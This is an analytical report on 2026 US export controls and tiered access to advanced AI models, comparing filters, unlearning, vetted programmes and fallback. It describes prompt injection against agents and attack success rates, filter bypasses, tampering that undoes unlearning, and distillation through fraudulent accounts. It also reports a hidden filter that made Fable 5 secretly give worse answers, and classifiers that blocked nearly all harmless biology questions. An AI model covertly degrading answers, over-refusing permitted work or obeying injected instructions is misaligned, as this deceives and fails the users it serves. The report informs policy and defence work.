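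The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about those services. But it says these grounds have never before been used for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person.

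A harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. If someone in Toronto sends a question to a model running in Virginia, only the answer crosses the border, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the two kinds of export that the letter targeted. An ordinary export is sending or taking an item out of the country, while a "deemed export" is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

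Past practice mostly counts against the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as the user received no technology or source code. In 2016, it said that theoretical or potential access to technology was not a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on a model's answers (distillation), so access gives away some of the technology. This argument would probably fail, according to the Harvard Law Review. The regulations explicitly say that giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

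Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Answers that help build tools for cyberattacks are one example. This argument would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would cover only particular answers, while the letter restricted the models as a whole. The government would then have to argue that a complete ban was necessary because the filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question would again depend on the factual dispute about the bypass.

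In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked this power. The inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency may already have. The bill was still pending when the June order ended.

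Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later the department lifted the order that Legion wanted the court to strike down. That left unresolved whether the department had the authority to issue the order, and the department had explicitly reserved the option to reimpose the requirement.

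### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much milder executive order. It asked agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework under which companies could let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licences or permits. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but officials shortened the period after lobbying.

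The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covered. The Atlantic Council objects that companies cannot plan around a secret standard. It wants Congress to require public criteria, a written finding before any shutdown and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. Encryption exporters faced a similar problem when the State Department refused licences for classified reasons.

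The first prominent case after the June order was GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would initially release the new models only to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It did this at the government's request and described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks.

No published order required the limited preview, so OpenAI's decision was legally voluntary. But two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor to take its best models offline, and OpenAI had good reason to think something similar could happen to it. HSF Kramer likewise doubts that the review process is really voluntary when the government can threaten companies with export controls.

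### The November 2026 rule

The US government returned to export rules, this time for chips, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing this service have 90 days to get a licence.

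The rule deals with remote access but largely avoids the legal difficulty of the June order. It requires a licence to ship or transfer chips, which are physical goods, and the remote customer matters only as the reason for the requirement, so the bureau did not have to argue that using a distant computer is itself an export.

The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau said it had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this removed the entry for model weights from the list of controlled items. So by late November, the United States had tightened its rules for the chips that run AI models but dropped the one listed control written specifically for model weights.

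### Mandated and voluntary tiers

| Measure | Who decided | Effect on foreign or unvetted users |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | US government | Limits on weights and chips, none on hosted models |
| First Mythos release, April 2026 | Anthropic | No access to Mythos |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Anthropic | The same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards |
| June 2026 order | US government | No access to either model |
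| Partial exemption, 26 June | US government | Mythos 5 only for listed organisations and their staff |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | No access at first |
| Fable 5 after 1 July | Anthropic, working with the government | A stricter classifier for everyone |

None of these measures legally required a company to build a weaker model for foreigners. The government restricted access, and the companies created the weaker versions. The companies' methods for assigning people to those versions, including vetting users and falling back to another model, are separate from the legal requirements.

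The 1990s encryption rules differed partly in the incentives they created. They made a 40-bit program much easier to export than a stronger one, so a company that wanted foreign customers had a clear reason to build a 40-bit version. The June letter named two models but gave no acceptable level of capability or safeguards, so Anthropic had no stated standard for designing an export edition of Fable 5. The only hint of what the government would accept was that Anthropic's less capable models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available worldwide.

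Companies may still learn to weaken their products in advance, because the government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic tightened its filters. A published threshold would make this more likely. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, they could add a category to the control list so that developers know where the limit is. Companies would then have the predictability they lacked in June, but they would also have a number to stay just below, as they did under the 40-bit limit.

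## How a model is made weaker and what else changes

To restrict their models in 2026, Anthropic put filters around Fable 5, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Developers can also offer an older or smaller model, or try to remove knowledge from a finished one. Some of these limits last much longer than others, and some may make a model less secure for the people who use it.

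### Filters around an unchanged model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of both models, the company made Fable 5 by adding classifiers that check for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and the development of the most advanced AI.

The cybersecurity filter works in two stages.

1. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by reading the numbers that the model computes internally as it works.
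2. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which Anthropic trained on examples of harmful hacking requests. The two verdicts together decide whether to block the conversation.

On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers instead of Fable 5.

Anthropic used ExploitBench to measure how reliably the filter triggers. In this test, models try to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the strong model had usually worked on the task for a while before the filter triggered. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 at hacking and did not publish separate scores for Fable 5.

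Anthropic also measured how well the filter resists attempts to get around it. It built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks, which models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of the tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. For this kind of misuse, the weaker models were more dangerous than the strong one because Anthropic had guarded them less heavily.

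In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts to get past filters very similar to Fable 5's succeeded twice, both times on simpler tasks. Competitors could not automate their attempts through the developer interface, so the competition probably made the filters look somewhat stronger than they were. The UK AI Security Institute got partly past Fable 5's own filters within days. Anthropic expects these filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them when somebody finds a general way through.

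The filters work only while Fable 5 stays a hosted model, because anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without them. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. But it doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising this.

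Fable 5 also briefly had a hidden filter. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the model gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building highly capable AI, without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had changed Fable 5 so that it either refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model, and told the user which it had done.

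Of these methods, this one is the most similar to TEA1, the radio cipher whose users did not know that their keys were short. The method was also technically easy. A provider that can notify users of a weaker answer can leave out the notification, and users would find it very hard to tell a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. The filters flagged fewer harmless requests than they did when Fable 5 came out, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

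### An older or smaller model

A provider can also give restricted users a model that never had the ability in question, so nobody needs to block or remove anything.

How much weaker the model is depends heavily on the task. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, both without extra filters, on flaws in Firefox 147. The models were given known crashes and had to turn them into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's usual protections absent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4 percent), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent of its trials. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely completed the attack.

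The difference was much smaller on CyberGym, a test in which a model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to trigger it. Mythos 5 triggered 83.8 percent of the 1,507 flaws, and Opus 4.8 triggered 78.1 percent. A rule limiting foreigners to Opus 4.8 would seem to withhold nearly all of the hacking ability to an official who looked only at the Firefox result, but very little to one who looked only at CyberGym.

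This kind of limit works for both hosted and open-weight models, at least at first. But users can train an open-weight model further or connect it to better tools, so its abilities at release are a minimum. The limit also matters less as other models improve. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

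A model can be weaker at hacking without being weaker at everything. Claude Opus 5, a successor to Opus 4.8, matched or beat Fable 5 on many tests and cost half as much. But it was worse at cyberattacks, in part because Anthropic had avoided training it on relevant material, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. A government that wanted foreigners to have a useful but less dangerous model would probably prefer one like this to an old one.

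### Removing material before training

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can achieve by leaving out training material. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then on a more selective mixture (mid-training), and finally reward it for good results on practice tasks (reinforcement learning). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of the earlier open-weight model Kimi K3 with much more of this later training.

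In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights but kept the general programming material.

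To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot also trained a version without it. In its test, the model gets a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to take control of the program. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The version trained on everything solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0 percent for the released version.

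Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81 percent is still far above the 33 percent that Kimi K3 scored (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The additional training would have raised the score by 57.5 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Maier calls the result more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests, and points out that 81 percent is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

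Two things probably explain why the removal did so little. Moonshot did not redo the original pretraining, so Kimi K3 kept whatever it had learned about security at that stage. And a model that gets better at understanding and debugging complicated programs will probably get better at attacking them too, even if it never sees an example of an attack. If the second reason is the main one, no amount of filtering would make a model bad at hacking while it was still excellent at programming.

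Moonshot wanted to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from extending what the most capable models could do, not to make it harmless. It said the model was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months, but it based this comparison on its own test, which outsiders could not check.

Because the limit is in the weights, it applies to both hosted and downloaded copies, and nobody can switch it off as they could a filter. But someone with the weights can train the model on the missing material, much of which is public. How well the limit survives this seems to depend on when the developer removed the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data from the start. Their models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject far better than models that had lost the knowledge only after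 training. However, the filtered models could still use such information when the prompt included it, and they were much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Their result concerned specialised facts, which a model can hardly work out without being shown them. Moonshot was trying to limit a skill that overlaps with ordinary programming, so the reduction may be easier to undo as well as smaller.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. It chose temporary guardrails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can download the model.

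### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Pretraining a large model again is very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model, which is called unlearning. The developer trains the model a little more, to do badly on the chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. Researchers usually test this with exam questions on both the chosen subject and others. After successful unlearning, the model does little better than guessing on the chosen subject, and its other scores hardly change.

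A model with a low score may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer show it. In studies from 2025, the second explanation usually fitted better. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small amount of further training could undo the best unlearning methods of the time. Because the knowledge returned so quickly, it had probably never left the weights.

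Unlearning is therefore a poor way to limit an open-weight model. It offers more protection in a hosted model, because users cannot retrain the model unless the provider sells that service. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed safety training from a hosted model through its provider's customisation service, but they note that a provider can detect such retraining and withdraw access.

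Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place and is at least as easy to reverse. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a benchmark of how readily models would assist terrorists, which found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. Toh and Jain conclude from such results that a regulator who approves the original weights learns little about altered copies, which anyone can alter again and pass on without the developer's knowledge.

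A government that required an open-weight model to be less capable could therefore expect the limit to last only if the developer had built it in from early in training. It could not rely on safeguards or unlearning added at the end. The limit on export-grade encryption was more durable, since the owner of a 40-bit browser generally could not lengthen its keys without getting a different version.

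### Resistance to hidden instructions

A less capable AI model could put its own user at risk if it were easier to trick.

This matters most for agents, models that use tools to act for someone, for example by reading email, browsing the web or changing code. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. It might then send out private files or add a flaw to a program. If weaker models follow hidden instructions more often, a rule that limits foreign users to weaker models also makes those users easier to attack.

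Anthropic tested this with attackers that could try repeatedly. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with every model using extended reasoning. Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was slightly worse at hacking overall than Mythos 5 and much better than Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 is an older, smaller model.

| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
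|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, model alone | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% | 12.71% |
| Coding, added safeguards | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% | 2.99% |
| Operating a computer, model alone | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% | 12.0% |
| Operating a computer, added safeguards | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% | 6.21% |
| Web browsing, model alone | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| Web browsing, added safeguards | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 24.7% |
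| Web browsing, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% | 1.16% |

The coding results support the worry. On its own, Opus 4.8 followed hidden instructions about 15 times as often as Mythos 5. Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's weights and resistance, so foreign customers who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June probably got a coding agent that was easier to attack. The same applies to any request that Fable 5's filters redirect to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6's coding figures are less informative, because the attacker had practised on that model.

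The browsing results are much less clear. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 resisted hidden instructions barely better than Opus 4.8, and worse than Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning turned off, which followed them in 17.8 percent of attempts. With the safeguards Anthropic was using at the time, Mythos 5 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.8. Updated safeguards then brought the rate close to zero for every model. A weaker model therefore does not have to be less secure if its provider protects it as well as the strong one. But these safeguards are part of the hosted product, so anyone who downloads a weak open model would have to supply their own.

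These tests are also severe, because the attackers could refine their attempts against the scenarios being tested, which real attackers usually cannot do. The percentages are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for estimating how often users lose data.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger comparison, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models from several companies. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

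Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 (1.0 percent) or the small Haiku 4.5 (1.3 percent). But across all the models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science exam was weak (r = -0.31) and could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the exam, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

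They also tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model worked on the others. The 44 attacks collected against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model in the competition between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks collected against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that work on a well-defended model will thus often work on less well-defended ones, while users of the better-defended models are largely safe from attacks developed on the others. In encryption, by contrast, weak options often endangered people who had strong ones.

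*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the worry that weaker models are more likely to follow hidden instructions. It tested 19 models on 40 realistic computing tasks with 56 kinds of hidden instruction, and on average 19.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5 followed the hidden instructions in 26.3 percent of runs, but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano did so in only 8.4 percent. GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs.

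This does not show that GPT-5-Nano was better at recognising an attack. Without any attack, it completed only 65 percent of the tasks, compared with 92.5 percent for GPT-5, and a model that gives up early or makes mistakes may also fail to do what an attacker wants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 percent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as resistance, because its runs stopped when they reached a spending limit. The user is still protected when an agent fails to send a password to an attacker, whatever the reason for the failure.

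How a company sets up an agent also made a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22 percent still worked. On a particularly vulnerable set of tasks, explicit warnings about hidden instructions reduced the attacks' average success rate across five models from 58.2 to 14.3 percent. With the warnings, Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the lowest rate of the five, at 1.4 percent.

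Smaller studies found no simple relationship with size either. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 42.5 percent on a 14-billion-parameter version, and only 27.1 percent on a Llama model about the size of the smaller Qwen. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was fully vulnerable to every attack tested, while an 8-billion-parameter model resisted one type. It included one model of each size, so it shows only that size alone does not protect a model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that the format in which a model receives a web page mattered more than its size. Plain text, which removes clues about where the content came from, increased the risk most for weaker models.

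Comparisons between models from the same company are the most relevant to a mandated weaker tier, because a company would normally offer its own weaker model. The results are mixed. In most tests the stronger Claude models were more resistant, but GPT-5 was less resistant than GPT-5-Nano. A model's age also matters. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, so a rule that kept foreign users on an old model would deny them this kind of improvement, even if a newer model of the same size were no more dangerous. The harm would then come from freezing the weaker tier, as it came from the fixed 40-bit limit on encryption.

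### The security of the code that models write

Insecure code could do more lasting damage than a manipulated agent because programs often stay in use long after the model that wrote them is retired. If weaker models wrote less secure code, a temporary restriction could leave flaws in foreign software for years.

The best-known broad comparison, however, found that newer and larger models were better at writing programs that worked but not much better at writing secure ones. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models programming tasks that they could solve either securely or insecurely. About 45 percent of the solutions contained a known type of security flaw. A company that used a smaller model would have had more code that failed to run, which it would notice, and about as much unsafe code.

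All of those models are more than a year old, and the best current ones may do better. The tasks were also short. In a large project, a stronger model might find and correct security mistakes that a weaker one would miss, and Veracode did not design its test to measure that.

Another 2025 test found that the security of a model's code could depend on who the code was for. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by adding irrelevant but politically sensitive details to programming requests. These included references to Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Without such details, 19 percent of the model's code had serious security flaws. When the request described an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent.

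The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in almost half of cases. Users can at least see a refusal, but someone who received working code with a security flaw would have had no reason to suspect that a place name had anything to do with the flaw.

CrowdStrike thought the insecure code for these groups was more likely a side effect of training than something DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model. It suggested that training the model to follow the government's political line, as Chinese rules require, may have given it negative associations with certain names, which then affected the code it wrote. This explanation is plausible but unproven. CrowdStrike used the downloadable model, so DeepSeek's online filters cannot have caused the effect.

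Everyone got the same DeepSeek-R1 weights, so it was not a weaker tier. But the tests show that a model can give some people less secure results even when no one has announced a restriction, and perhaps when no one intended one. A developer that trains a model to be less helpful on one subject, or to one group, could cause similar side effects. To find them, the developer would have to test the model's ordinary work for the affected users as well as the subject it meant to restrict.

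### Refusals and languages other than English

A model's safeguards also protect other people from its users. A weaker model that refused harmful requests less reliably could make its users more dangerous to others, even if it was less capable of helping them.

Anthropic's tests show no general decline in safety in its weaker models. Given harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, without additional instructions, Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly 97.46 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 97.71 percent, slightly more often than the stronger Mythos 5 at 97.09 percent. The weaker models wrongly refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects more often, though all three rates were very low, at 0.35 percent for Opus 4.8, 0.40 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.03 percent for Mythos 5.

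The models differed more when they worked as coding agents. Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.6 percent of malicious requests, such as writing malware, while Opus 4.8 refused 95.2 percent. Mythos 5 refused 90.3 percent, so the strongest model was again not the most cautious. Anthropic reports that the newer Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more often than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

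None of this settles whether safeguards are weaker for people who write in other languages, which matters for a tier made up of foreigners. Anthropic combined the results for the seven languages into one figure, which could hide a poor result in one of them. If each language had the same number of requests and Opus 4.8 reached 99 percent in six of them, its result in the seventh could be as low as 88 percent. All seven are major languages, and developers usually have much less material for training and testing safeguards in smaller ones. A government that assigned a weaker model to speakers of smaller languages would need separate results for each language.

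## How users are assigned to a tier

The export rules of the 1990s sorted customers by who they were, mostly by where they lived and sometimes by whether they ran a bank. AI companies check identity too, but they also sort by what the user asks, so the same person can get the strong model for one question and a weaker one for the next.

### Vetted access programmes

A request often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. That person may want to fix the flaws or exploit them. In February 2026, OpenAI therefore started a vetted access programme, which gives approved people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions.

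By November, Trusted Access had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products, and had two levels. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams, whose work includes analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. The main benefit of either level is that certain models refuse fewer security requests.

| Models | Everyone else | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
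|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
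| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, but Red is normally open only to businesses. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could contribute to security in general. OpenAI's listed requirements for individuals include identity verification and hardware security keys, small devices that make it harder to take over an account. After an organisation is approved, someone there must still turn on access for particular users or projects. The organisation is not allowed to pass that access on to its own customers.

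For most of the models in the table, approval loosens restrictions on something everyone already uses. Server-Gated Cryptography worked in much the same way, with a bank's special certificate turning on strong encryption that was already in the customer's browser.

Anthropic at first had no application process and itself chose about 40 organisations for Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. This left out people with a good claim to Mythos Preview. Tech Brew (2026) reported that a group of unauthorised users had the model while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend US government networks, was still without it.

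Anthropic later opened two programmes that organisations can apply to, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the cybersecurity programme offers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but not the newer Opus 5.5. A vetted defender may therefore have to choose between a newer model and a less restricted one.

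### Failures of identity checks

The unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites Bloomberg's finding that they belonged to a private chat group and that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They were still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, they proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

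David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He also concluded, without giving evidence, that China must already have the model. His first point still seems right, because a provider that vets an organisation has not vetted each of its employees and contractors, and anyone who gains access receives the version with fewer restrictions.

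False accounts are a larger problem. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. They used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' traffic with that of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

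These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and it published only part of the evidence. If the figures are right, each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns only by comparing many accounts. It then tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes people had most often used to set up false accounts. At least one of these routes was meant for trusted users.

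The June 2026 order required Anthropic to distinguish people by nationality, which is harder than blocking a country. A Canadian student in Chicago counted as a foreign person even if her internet address and bank card were American. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of everyone who used a model it had released to hundreds of millions of people, including employees who share a company's account and may never have given Anthropic their names.

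The partial exemption two weeks later avoided the difficulty by listing organisations instead of checking individuals. With enough notice, a provider could ask every user for a passport, as some banks do. Passport checks would probably stop ordinary foreign customers more reliably than determined ones, given how easily resellers got around the ban on China.

### One flagged question

On 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and a weaker model answered, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This is an example of fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how fallback works in the company's own apps.

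1. Classifiers check the question along with everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories.
2. If a classifier flags something, it stops Fable 5 from answering.
3. The same request goes to an Opus model in the same conversation. At launch this was always Opus 4.8.
4. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
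5. The conversation stays with Opus until the user selects Fable 5 again. The original question is still there, so it may trigger the classifier a second time.

Users can turn this off, in which case the conversation pauses and they decide what to do. Developers who connect their software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects independent tests that show much higher rates in some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw fallback on about 8 percent of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the figure was about 35 percent. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 in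 June was mostly using Opus 4.8. On a graduate-level science exam, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong.

Anthropic knew that many of these alarms would be false. Its cybersecurity classifiers also block a range of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

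In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 around the time of its launch. Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology, where the danger is presumably greater. They blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. With 15 questions per subject the rates are rough, but they show fairly clearly that the classifiers were reacting to biology in general rather than to dangerous biology.

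Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's training rules, described harmless uses in detail with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. In August it reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in its own testing. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up for fewer fallbacks.

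Opus 4.8 remained the fallback for hacking requests sent to Fable 5, as well as those sent to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep Opus 4.8 running after most customers have moved to newer models, or at least must choose a replacement before retiring it.

### Worse answers without notice

Fable 5's short-lived hidden filter left Fable 5 to answer requests about AI development instead of passing them to another model. The original system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, named three possible ways to make those answers worse: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal computations while it worked, and giving it a little extra training. Anthropic expected the filter to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, nearly all of it from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

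Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. It gave its reasons for hiding the limit only after the backlash, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let Anthropic release it sooner and with very few false alarms.

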